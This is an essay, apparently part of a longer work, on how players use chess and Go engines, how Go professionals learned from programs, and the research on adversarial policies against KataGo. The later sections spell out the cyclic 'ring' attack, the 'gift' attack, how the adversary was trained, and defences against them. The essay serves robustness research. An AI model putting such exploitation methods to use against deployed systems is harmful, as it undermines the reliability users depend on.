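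Leko then moved his queen to d3, which left White in a losing position. Kramnik moved his king. Pushing the pawn would have given him a second queen with check on move 30, but he would still have lost to Black's attack. Leko sacrificed his bishop on f3, gave check with his knight and then captured a pawn on c3 with it. He had to see that taking a white knight with his queen, which looks more natural, would only have led to a draw. When Kramnik captured the knight on c3, Leko's queen recaptured with check and went on to take the rook in the corner. Kramnik resigned after Black's 32nd move.

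People who examined the game disagreed about how the preparation had failed. Mig Greengard, a commentator, was surprised because the engine Fritz found the refutation in 20 seconds, although it misjudged the line with the second queen for a few minutes. The New York Sun reported that computer analysis favoured White and that the position was too complicated for a computer. Both accounts may be right if their analyses started at different points in the sequence. Mathias Feist, one of Fritz's programmers, suggested that Kramnik's team had stopped its analysis a move or two early. The moves before the refutation were forced, so an engine would have missed it unless the team let it run for a very long time. Feist also thought the team might have known about the problem and Kramnik might have forgotten that he had to play the queen to d1.

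Accounts of Leko's part differ too. ChessBase and The New York Sun credit him with finding the win at the board, but Kelemen, writing more than 20 years later, says that Leko's team had analysed the position for longer and already knew about the win. The reports from the time seem more reliable, partly because Leko spent so much time on moves that he could have played from memory if his team had already found them.

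If Feist's first explanation is right, Kramnik's team could have prevented the loss by running the engine for a few minutes on the position after the queen sacrifice. The position was worth the time because White was a queen down and depended on one pawn. Kramnik could also have checked the line at the board, and Feist thought he might have seen the danger if he had done so instead of relying on his preparation. Kramnik would not have needed to find Leko's whole attack, since any serious doubt about the sacrifice was a reason to take the draw on move 23.

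### Caruana against Giri, 2016

Caruana blames an engine for his trouble against Anish Giri in the second round of the 2016 Candidates. He had White and used what he calls his team's big idea against the Berlin. Giri answered with a move that left Black better, although Caruana had made no mistake of his own. Caruana says Giri "refuted engine analysis over the board".

Caruana did not name the move, but reports from the day suggest which one he meant. The Week in Chess' *Karjakin wins after Nakamura blunder in Candidates Round 2* (2016) records that Caruana moved his queen back to d1 on move 14, which was new, and that Giri replied by moving a pawn to f6. ChessBase (2016) called Giri's reply provocative because it allowed a white pawn to advance to e6, deep in Black's half of the board. Its reporter thought Caruana had some pressure but too little time to take risks.

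The game remained unbalanced. On move 28 Caruana offered to exchange queens, which strengthened Black's advanced d-pawn. The Week in Chess considered the offer inaccurate. Three moves later Giri captured a knight, missing a pawn move that might have given him the better position. They agreed to a draw on move 42. Caruana also remembers gaining some advantage later on, so his account may be compatible with ChessBase's impression of pressure. But he was speaking ten years afterwards, and he misremembered the first round, in which he played Hikaru Nakamura rather than Giri.

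If f6 was the move, his team could have tested it by playing it on the board and starting a new search from there. An engine may only briefly examine a reply that it ranks low, especially when searching from several moves earlier. One of the seconds could also have taken Black's side without an engine and listed every reply a strong player might seriously consider. The team could then have checked each one, including those the engine had ranked low.

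Both games are memorable because the preparation failed, and they don't show how often that happens, since nobody publishes the thousands of engine lines that turned out to be sound. Caruana also beat Anand in the tenth round of the same tournament, in a game chess24 described as important for chess theory. Ten years later, the Uzbek grandmaster Javokhir Sindarov won the Candidates with preparation that gave him winning positions from the opening in several games, according to Vaibhav Suri, who coached one of his rivals. Both failures also happened before chess engines used neural networks, so they are better evidence of how players check their work than of how often current engines are wrong.

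### The title match of 2026

Sindarov played Gukesh for the world title in Geneva in November and December 2026, and led by two wins at the halfway point. In their comments on the third and sixth games, both players talked about preparation and notes but not engines, so we can only infer their use of engines from how they played.

In the third game, Gukesh had Black and played his opening moves very quickly. Sindarov said afterwards that his team had examined Gukesh's fifth move, but "not that deep", according to The New Indian Express' *Sindarov admits Gukesh out-prepared him in third game*. He thought he had reached a very good position, then realised that Gukesh knew everything until about move 15. Sindarov drew after getting down to about seven seconds on his clock.

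In the sixth game Sindarov had Black and chose the Hyperaccelerated Dragon, a sharp line his team had prepared before the match. He had won the previous game, and the team expected Gukesh to prepare for something solid like the Petrov Defence. On move 13 Sindarov gave up a rook for a knight. Magnus Carlsen, commentating, said Gukesh must be wondering whether he was playing Sindarov or Sindarov's preparation. In Hindustan Times' *World Chess Championship*, Carlsen adds that a player facing such a sacrifice knows the opponent has studied it and can infer that his own position is not better. A prepared move can therefore influence an opponent who cannot see the evaluation behind it.

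Gukesh had studied the opening too, but he could not recall his notes after Black's pawn move to f6, ETV Bharat's *Game 6 Gukesh vs Sindarov* (2026) reports. After 15 moves he had about 43 minutes for the next 25, and Sindarov had about 71, according to Tiền Phong's *Tranh ngôi Vua cờ thế giới 2026* (2026). On move 19 Sindarov could have taken a draw by repeating the position. He moved a knight to the edge of the board instead, although the position was not objectively winning or losing, according to The New Indian Express's *World Chess Championship*. He later said he might have taken the draw if Gukesh had had more time. Gukesh made three poor queen and rook moves and resigned on move 25.

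Secrecy limits what anyone can learn from a match in progress. *Support cast behind champion & challenger*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Gukesh would not reveal his team until the match was over, though everyone knew that Gajewski was with him. Gajewski was equally careful in 2024, speaking openly about that match only after Gukesh had won it. By then he could describe an early defeat as a useful warning. If Gukesh had lost, people might have taken the same defeat as evidence that the team had prepared poorly.

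### Games in which engines are legal

Competitions that let players consult engines during the game should be the best place to see what a person adds. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to win an online "freestyle" tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov later credited their success to how they worked with the engines rather than to their strength as players. But people could still occasionally beat engines in 2005, so a person with a good method had plenty of engine errors to correct.

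Engines now make fewer errors for players to correct. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the main international federation allows engines, the great majority of top-level games end in draws. According to Stockfish's documentation, the draw rate between engines of similar strength approaches 100 per cent from balanced openings, especially with more time and powerful hardware.

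The high number of draws in correspondence chess makes human skill hard to measure. The documentation describes an engine match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. That is a convincing victory, but the winner scores only 58.5 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 60 rating points. Engine testers start games from positions where one side already has a clear advantage, so that small differences in strength decide more games. Correspondence games normally start from the ordinary opening position, so a player who improves on her engine's choices may draw just as often as one who copies them. She may still contribute by choosing an opening that suits her opponent badly, or by deciding which moves to analyse with a day of computing time.

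### Learning with and without an engine

Players also disagree about how much to use engines while learning. *The Engine Is An Oracle* argues for heavy use. Its author analyses about four fast games a day and can almost always understand why the engine rates a move poorly, sometimes after playing out a few more moves. He thinks many amateurs dismiss good advice by calling it an "engine move". He argues that players need prompt, accurate feedback to improve, and that few can afford a coach who is always available.

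He still recommends thinking before consulting the engine. In one exercise, the reader studies a position for ten minutes, then uses the engine to explain the best play for both sides and why the plausible alternatives fail. He also tells players to concentrate on large changes in the evaluation. They should be able to find the reason a move takes the position from 0 to +5, while a change from +5 to +8 makes little practical difference because White is winning either way.

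Hindustan Times reports that during his early training, Gukesh was deliberately kept away from engines until his rating passed 2,500, about grandmaster level. Anand warned in 2019 that engines give answers so easily that "you may not do the work". A player who has learned to judge positions without an engine can form an opinion before seeing its evaluation, and then has a reason to investigate when the two differ.

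*Gukesh Dommaraju*, a profile by the international chess federation (FIDE), places him in a "computer generation" that learned from engines rather than books. This seems to contradict the newspaper's account that he started without engines, but he became a grandmaster at 12 and so has had them for most of his professional career. His success shows that a player can reach the top after starting without engines. It does not show that he would have been weaker had he started with them, because we cannot observe how he would have developed that way. Experiments with chess players can address that question better than one champion's biography.

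## What professional Go records show about learning from programs

Go allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison than chess because strong programs arrived suddenly. Until 2016, Go programs played far worse than professionals. Then AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, a strong version of the free program Leela came out in February 2017, and its successor Leela Zero followed that October. Professionals may not consult a program during an official game, so if their moves improved after those dates, they must have learned something before the game. Researchers can look for such improvement because archives hold the full move records of nearly all major games.

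### Scoring a move

The studies of move quality all use much the same method. A program looks at the position that a professional faced, chooses its own move, and estimates the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, calculate the score as

quality = 100 − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the player's move).

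If the program gives its own move a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move 52 per cent, the player scores 97. A player who chooses the program's move scores 100.

### Better openings

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, scored 749,190 moves from 24,973 major games between 2015 and 2019. That is exactly 30 moves per game, so the main result concerns openings. Before strong programs were public, the average professional move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's choice. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30 per cent. Over a player's 15 opening moves, the typical total loss fell from about 37 points to about 26.

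Players of all levels improved, and the less skilled improved most. An earlier version of the study, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), also reports that players under 28 gained 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Players also made fewer serious errors, and their worst mistake in a game lost them 4 to 7 fewer points.

Professionals' score rose by about 0.007 points a quarter before 2017 and about 0.12 afterwards, so the earlier trend accounts for little of the later improvement. Choi and colleagues also compared China and South Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was intense, with Japan, where it was much weaker. Chinese and Korean players gained 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players. Japanese professionals could use the programs too, so this comparison probably understates the effect.

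Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used South Korea's compulsory military service as another comparison. They scored 1.3 million moves by professionals, some of whom were in the army and had little or no access to Go programs. Players with access improved after Leela Zero came out, while those in the army did not, except in one month. But soldiers could play at most one tournament a month, so they had less practice against opponents who were learning from the programs. A modest improvement would also have been hard to detect in so few games.

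The same study found almost no improvement in the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero. Players could study AlphaGo's games then, but could not use it to analyze their own positions. Leela Zero let them try any move and see its estimated win rate and the likely continuation. Shin and colleagues call this access to the program's "reasoning processes", though players saw numbers and sequences of moves rather than reasons. Players may have benefited simply because they could test as many moves and positions as they liked.

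### New moves

In their larger 2023 study, Shin and colleagues used KataGo to score 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. Move quality stayed almost flat for 66 years and then rose sharply. Karlsson concluded in a popular essay that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest players of the past. He later corrected this because the graph he had relied on showed only the average and the uncertainty around it, not the spread between players.

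The study also measured how early in each game the first novel move appeared. If the first nine moves had occurred in an earlier game but the first ten had not, move 10 was the novel move. Novel moves began to appear earlier after strong programs arrived, and their quality improved. The table shows the study's estimates of move quality, in percentage points of win rate, compared with other moves before 2016.

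| Type of move | Before strong programs | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

New moves improved almost twice as much as other moves, but were still slightly worse than them. Each game has only one new move among the 60, so new moves account directly for only about 3 per cent of the total improvement. The title's claim that AI improves decisions "by increasing novelty" therefore depends on some indirect effect, such as players thinking more freely about the rest of the opening. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

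### Fewer patterns

Go players learn standard sequences for the corners, called joseki, which are meant to give both sides a fair result. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked the first eight alternating moves in a corner, using about 15 million moves from nearly 70,000 games played by more than 1,700 professionals between 2003 and 2021. The most popular patterns from before 2017 quickly went out of use. A pattern that had hardly appeared before became the most common, rising to 18.7 per cent of the total.

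Players also converged on a smaller set of patterns. The four most common had made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total for years, and their share rose to as much as 37 per cent. The study's Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. That is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

The best players converged most on the same patterns. In 2021 the ten most common patterns accounted for 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that strong players understand the program's recommendations better and can work out how to continue. Their finding that weaker players' move quality improved more is consistent with this, since weaker players had more mistakes to remove.

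If the program is right about these patterns, players lose little competitively by using fewer of them. But when professionals favoured many different sequences, their games tested those sequences against one another. Now that many rely on the same few, an error in the program's judgement could go unnoticed for longer.

### Memory or judgement?

Better openings could mean that professionals judge positions better, or that they have memorised better moves. Shin and colleagues tested the second explanation. The improvement remained after they removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched the program's first choice. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's first choice also improved. Quality rose in moves 21 to 50 as well, even though about 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before by move 21. To check whether players had copied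 their new moves from programs, the researchers added 600,000 moves from program-against-program games to the older records, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale argues that these tests misunderstand how people memorise Go. Chess players memorise whole positions, but Go players memorise local patterns, and early in the game the corners barely affect one another. In the blogger's example, a practice game, the whole-board position was new from move 7, but by move 36 both players were still using only moves they had memorised for the part of the board where they were playing.

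The test that removed the program's first choices has a similar weakness, because players can also memorise its second or fifth choice, and opponents can memorise replies. Early in the game, more than ten moves are often almost equally good, and professionals know many of them. The blogger estimates that a typical tournament game, which lasts about 240 moves, requires only five to ten real decisions before move 60. On this view, professionals have copied better openings but play no better once they have to think for themselves.

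The evidence on when the improvement stops is less clear than the blogger suggests. The 60-move limit comes from the 2023 paper, which analysed only those moves because the researchers expected most of the learning to occur there. Shin and colleagues had earlier found gains in each player's first 50 moves, which take a game to about move 100, but none from each player's 51st move to the 140th. The 2023 paper, however, reports later-stage gains only up to move 50 of the game. The cutoff matters because if professionals do play better between moves 60 and 100, memorised corner patterns are a weaker explanation, since fights by then usually involve several parts of the board.

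Openings may also be the easiest part of the game to learn from a program, because similar positions recur across games and a player can reuse what she learns from one. Shin and colleagues suggest that the middle game may be too complex and too varied for players to learn new strategies from it. A professional could then understand her openings well and still not play the middle game any better. This explanation fits the data as well as memorisation does, but that fit is not positive evidence of understanding.

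Win rates may also understate improvement in the middle game. On an empty board, the blogger's program gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning with 7.5 points of compensation for moving second, and 44 per cent with 6.5. One point can therefore change the win rate by 16 percentage points in a close game. If win rates follow an S-shaped curve (the logistic function), the same one-point mistake lowers the win rate by about 7.5 percentage points for a player at 90 per cent and by less than 1 for a player at 99 per cent. Better openings may keep games close for longer, so that later mistakes lower the win rate more. Professionals could therefore lose fewer points on the board in the middle game than they used to without any improvement in their win-rate scores.

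On the other hand, Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on later moves. The extra time should improve those later moves even if professionals have learned nothing about the middle game. If a study that scored moves in points still found no improvement in the middle game, that would support the blogger's pessimistic view.

A better test of understanding would look only at how players reply to clear mistakes in a familiar pattern. A player who has only memorised a corner sequence may not know how to punish an opponent's error in it. The existing test counts every departure from the program's first choice, including equally good moves that players may have studied. An experiment that taught chess grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero tests understanding more directly.

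### Copying moves they cannot explain

Some professionals say they imitate programs. A February 2026 MIT Technology Review article, reposted by Fanatical Futurist (2026), reports that players now train to reproduce the program's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand why it chose them. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, whom fans call "Shintelligence", starts each day with KataGo and follows the blue spot that marks its suggested move.

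According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, Shin matches the program's choice more than 37 per cent of the time. That rate may not be unusually high, since the 2023 study found that about 40 per cent of professional opening moves since 1950 matched KataGo's. But agreement may be easier in openings, so the two numbers are hard to compare. Neither number measures how many of the matching moves a player found independently.

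*Article* (towforce, 2026), a post on a computer chess forum, quotes excerpts from the same article. In them, a top player named Kim says the program seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, objects to copying the program at all: "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". His objection is about the purpose of Go. A player who cares only about winning has good reason to copy a move she can't explain, although she must then continue without help, like a chess player whose opponent departs from the lines she prepared.

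A professional who memorises a program's moves also has to learn when to abandon them. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that programs taught players to leave almost any standard sequence early if the rest of the board warrants it. KataGo's strength in the opening comes from combining pieces of many patterns to suit the whole position, so a player who only memorises the moves copies only part of that strength.

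Shin used both memory and judgement in his handicap match against KataGo, where his two extra stones were worth about 18 points. In the second game he got through a huge, complicated corner sequence without a mistake because, Morse says, he had memorised KataGo's own answers. He then fought the program in the late middle game and still won. He won the third game by 11.5 points, so he gave up only about 7 points of his head start. Another program, FineArt, wins about 90 per cent of its games against professionals at the same handicap. Morse thinks KataGo's settings made it less aggressive than it should have been, and one exceptional player's three games are weak evidence about the profession. They do show that a player can use a program heavily and still play strongly on their own.

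### The program marks the answers

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, argue that a superhuman program provides an "objective standard" for human moves. It is probably the best standard available, but it isn't independent of what the players learned. Korean professionals trained with Leela Zero, and two of the research groups then used Leela Zero to score them. If the program wrongly rates move A 3 percentage points above move B, a professional who switches from B to A has got worse, but the study would record a 3-point improvement.

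Most of the measured improvement is probably real, because these programs beat every professional and so must usually be right where they differ from professionals. Game results provide a partial check. Choi and colleagues found that better-scoring moves led to more wins. Digital Watch reports that several women have reached the finals of major international tournaments for the first time, after programs gave them training that elite male circles had denied them. But game results only compare players with one another, so they would not reveal a bad move that everyone had adopted.

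As in chess, a second program can't reveal errors that both programs make. Researchers have also found types of positions that KataGo misjudges badly. These are probably too rare in professional openings to affect the averages much. But if a professional played the right move in a position that KataGo misjudged, a study that used KataGo to score the game would count her move as a mistake.

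## Adversarial tests of superhuman Go programs

Researchers found KataGo's worst known mistakes by training a second program to beat it. Such a program, called an adversarial policy, learns to defeat one particular opponent and need not play well against others. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them. The second won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any human, although beginners at Go can beat the adversary.

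Wang and colleagues looked for positions where KataGo fails, whether or not they would arise in an ordinary game. Archives of professional games, by contrast, contain the positions that arise when both players try to play well.

### A ring that looks safe

Players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

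The cyclic attack targets a group of stones that forms a closed loop. The attacker places a few stones that look dead, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. For a long time KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, capturing some of those outside, or connecting it to another of its groups. It usually does none of these because it rates the ring as safe. KataGo loses the ring once it no longer has time to do any of them.

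In one game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. On move 20 the adversary started the small group that would end up inside the ring, and on move 74 it began encircling the ring, which took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that even someone who had played for a few months might find. After that move, it could no longer save the ring or the game.

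KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of a game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. A player who used this estimate to decide when to doubt KataGo would have had almost no warning before it was too late. This is a real case of the problem shown in the earlier invented table of confidence scores, where a system was very confident on cases that it mostly got wrong.

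David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that it may make this mistake because its neural network passes information about liberties from stone to stone. In a ring, that information would come back to where it started. If the network can't detect this, it counts the same liberties again, so a ring with three liberties might look as safe as a group with six or nine.

Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, taken from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. The change altered the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best moves or any group's liberties, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring shape causes the error, although it doesn't confirm that the network counts liberties twice.

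### Training an opponent for one program

The adversary started with a small network set to random values and learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own turns so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but not read its internal values, and during games it could only make legal moves.

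An adversary that started with random play would lose nearly every game to full-strength KataGo and learn very slowly, so the researchers first trained it against weak early versions and moved to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it was beating the strongest network, they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits a move. The adversary trained on about a million games, compared with about 57 million for KataGo.

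The first adversary won differently, by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the adversary could then pass and win. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had switched off the features that imitate human custom. Both facts are evidence against the suspicion some people had that KataGo was following the human custom of agreeing at the end which stones are dead.

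They then changed KataGo's code so that it couldn't pass too early. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But when the researchers repeated the training against it, the new adversary learned the cyclic attack, which also worked against the original KataGo, as the table shows.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
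| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is superhuman at about 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary played only 50 games at that setting, so its true win rate could be anywhere from just under 60 to just over 80 per cent. Even a win rate near 60 per cent is remarkable for a player that loses to beginners.

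### Why a longer search is not enough

A chess player who doubts an engine's evaluation can often correct it by letting the engine search longer. Longer search also helps KataGo with rings, but only partly. The researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each game from which it could still have won. At 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

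These games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against light search. The final version set deeper traps. In a sample of games that KataGo lost with light search, its decisive mistake came about 6.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with about 8.4 moves in games it lost at 10 million visits, so it had to look further ahead to detect the threat. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits, roughly 100 times what programs use in tournaments against one another. It still chose a losing move in all five.

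### Beating the program by hand

The adversary is a poor Go player, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, another strong program. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs. The adversary also often mispredicted the programs' moves, because it still used KataGo's network to predict them.

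People transferred the attack to other programs better than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the server, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. He then gave it handicaps of three, five and nine stones and won each time. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, had two extra stones when he won his match against KataGo. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each.

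*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary of the research for general readers, describes the strategy as simple enough to teach. Players have since used it against several programs, including the commercial FineArt. An attacker can therefore learn the method from a free program and use it against one whose network they have never seen.

### Three attempts at a defence

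Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. He spent hours choosing them by hand and included near-identical examples in which the ring had different numbers of liberties. About 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games started from such positions, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits after further training against the improved KataGo.

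In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two defences of their own. The table gives the results of new cyclic attacks. The last column shows the computing power used to train the attacker as a percentage of that used to train the version it attacked. By this measure, the original adversary's training used about 10 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's, while Wang and colleagues had estimated 14 per cent.

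| Version attacked | Visits per move | Won by the attacker | Attacker's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

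The rise from 47 to 75 per cent shows that 17 months of training on ring positions had not removed KataGo's weakness. Each version faced a different attacker, so the rise doesn't prove that KataGo became easier to beat.

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, each new version of KataGo usually beat every adversary it had already faced, but a newly trained adversary could still defeat it. All nine adversaries used rings that differed mainly in size, location and the shape of the stones inside. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have learned to defend against each one largely separately.

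The defence made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the final version at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defence also weakened ordinary play, and the undefended KataGo beat the final version in 66 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Training the adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

The third defence tested Wu's proposal that a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches, might learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones. KataGo and the other programs that lost to the attack probably all use such networks. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. It won two of three games against professionals, and the project's website,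 *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. A cyclic attack still beat it in 78 per cent of games when it used twice as many visits.

That attacker used more than four times as much computing power as the transformer program, so the result doesn't show that an attack on it would take little computing power. The original adversary had never played a transformer but still won 2.5 per cent of games against this one at 512 visits, so convolutional networks are not the whole explanation for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns by playing itself. If neither side can exploit rings, the games may never correct the mistake.

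The researchers also found a failure that did not involve rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones in a position where KataGo needs to recapture one immediately. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, so one of the opponent's dead groups comes back to life. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but it worked less well against deeper search. The network's input marks the moves this rule forbids, so it already included the information needed to avoid the trap.

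### What a person sees

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness. A program fails it if an observer who knows everything about a game could choose a moment to hand the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill, and that person would consistently and deliberately do much better. None of the programs they tested meets this standard, because an amateur can defend against the attacks virtually every time. Against a ring attack, she only has to capture the stones inside the ring, which have few liberties and no way to escape. Against the gift attack, she connects her two stones instead of offering them.

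The observer in this definition decides when to override the program, which is the hardest part of the job. A player without an observer would have to anticipate the program's failures or play better than it everywhere. KataGo's users were in that position before 2022. Almost any of them could have saved a ring of stones if someone had pointed it out, but they had no reason to look for one while KataGo showed a win rate of 99 per cent.

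Now that players know about rings, they can check any ring-shaped group themselves by counting its liberties and seeing whether it can escape. Players will spot most rings because they are easy to see, and will rarely check unnecessarily because rings are uncommon. Each check also takes far less time than analysing the whole position. This is close to the best case for overriding a stronger system, but checking rings doesn't protect against the gift attack or weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

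As another example, Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by following one rule. If White plays between two of the columns, Black connects those two; otherwise Black connects any other pair. The plan is simple, but one mistake anywhere in a long sequence ruins it. When KataGo played both sides from this position, it lost as Black 40 per cent of the time.

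### What developers have fixed

KataGo's developers had dealt with earlier weaknesses one at a time, which required someone to notice each problem first. Go programs often misjudge ladders, which are long sequences of forced moves that can run across the board and are among the first tactics a beginner learns. Wu wrote a separate routine that detects ladders and passes the result to the network. He also gave the network liberty counts and trained it on a large collection of variations from one especially complicated opening.

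Developers already had a general idea of where to look. *Updates and a New Run*, a 2019 post about KataGo on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, listed blind spots for specific unusual shapes among the known weaknesses of superhuman Go programs. But Wang and colleagues had not heard of the problem with rings until their adversary exploited it, and nobody knew that a player could produce such positions at will. Automated search made the warning specific enough for players to use.

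Go programs still struggle with circular groups, according to Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, which was adapted from a podcast interview and published on 23 March 2026. The article also mentions analysis on small boards and Igo Hatsuyōron 120, a famous problem that the programs of 2019 could not solve because of its unusual shapes.

The size of the remaining weakness is harder to establish. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and players now use later versions. Version 1.20.0 of KaTrain, a program for studying Go, comes with KataGo 1.18.1. The 56 per cent win rate at 65,536 visits was therefore against an older network. A new attack might do worse against the current one, but finding out would require training an attacker against it.

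### Who chooses the positions

Ring-shaped groups are very uncommon in ordinary games, so a user might reasonably ignore the problem. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Professionals still study with KataGo. According to an interview by Lantz, users donate computing power to its training, partly because they find it useful for study.

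This attitude is sensible for study. When a professional reviews a game between two people, neither player was trying to mislead the program she uses for analysis. The program's errors about rings of stones will affect few of her conclusions, and she can check those positions herself. She has less protection against rare errors of other kinds, but no particular reason to expect them in the positions she studies.

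The rarity of positions that a program misplays protects a user only if no opponent seeks them out, and Pelrine deliberately steered his games towards rings. Wang and colleagues name automated financial trading as a field where similar failures could be serious. Other traders would profit from finding a trading program's weak spots.

An adversary's win rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will meet a failure. An adversary could win 97 per cent of its games against KataGo whether KataGo misjudges one ordinary game in a hundred or one in a million. To estimate that rate, someone would have to collect ordinary games, find the ring-shaped groups in them and check KataGo's evaluations. The adversary's wins prove that KataGo fails in some positions and that an opponent can reach them. The computing power used to find the attack is an upper limit on how much is needed, since a better method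 might use less.

A failed attack proves less than a successful one. At one point the original adversary lost all 400 games against a defended version of KataGo that was using search. By the rule of three, its true win rate was probably below 0.75 per cent, but that bound applied only to the adversary at that stage of its training. After more training, it won nearly half its games against the same network when that network used more search.

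### Finding errors without knowing the answer

Wang and colleagues could recognise KataGo's mistakes because KataGo lost the games and a Go expert could find the losing moves. In many chess positions, nobody knows the right evaluation. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, therefore compared a chess model's evaluations of equivalent positions, where any difference means that at least one evaluation is wrong.

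Suppose someone takes a position with White to move, swaps the colors of all the pieces, flips the board from top to bottom and gives Black the move. The player to move faces the same problem in both positions, so the true value is the same. If an engine gives that player an expected score of 0.70 in the first position and 0.55 in the second, the evaluations differ by 0.15, so at least one must be wrong by 0.075 or more.

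A grandmaster could run this check on an engine far stronger than she is, because she only needs to know that the positions are equivalent. If the evaluations disagreed, she would have a reason to run a longer search or analyse the position herself. She would learn much less if they agreed, because an engine that gave every position an expected score of 0.50 would pass every such test, and so would one that made the same mistake in both versions.

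Rotating the board would probably not expose KataGo's problem with rings, because rotation leaves a ring intact. The pairs of Go positions that differed by one stone did expose it, using much the same method as the chess test. But somebody had to suspect rings already and know that the stone hardly mattered to the game.

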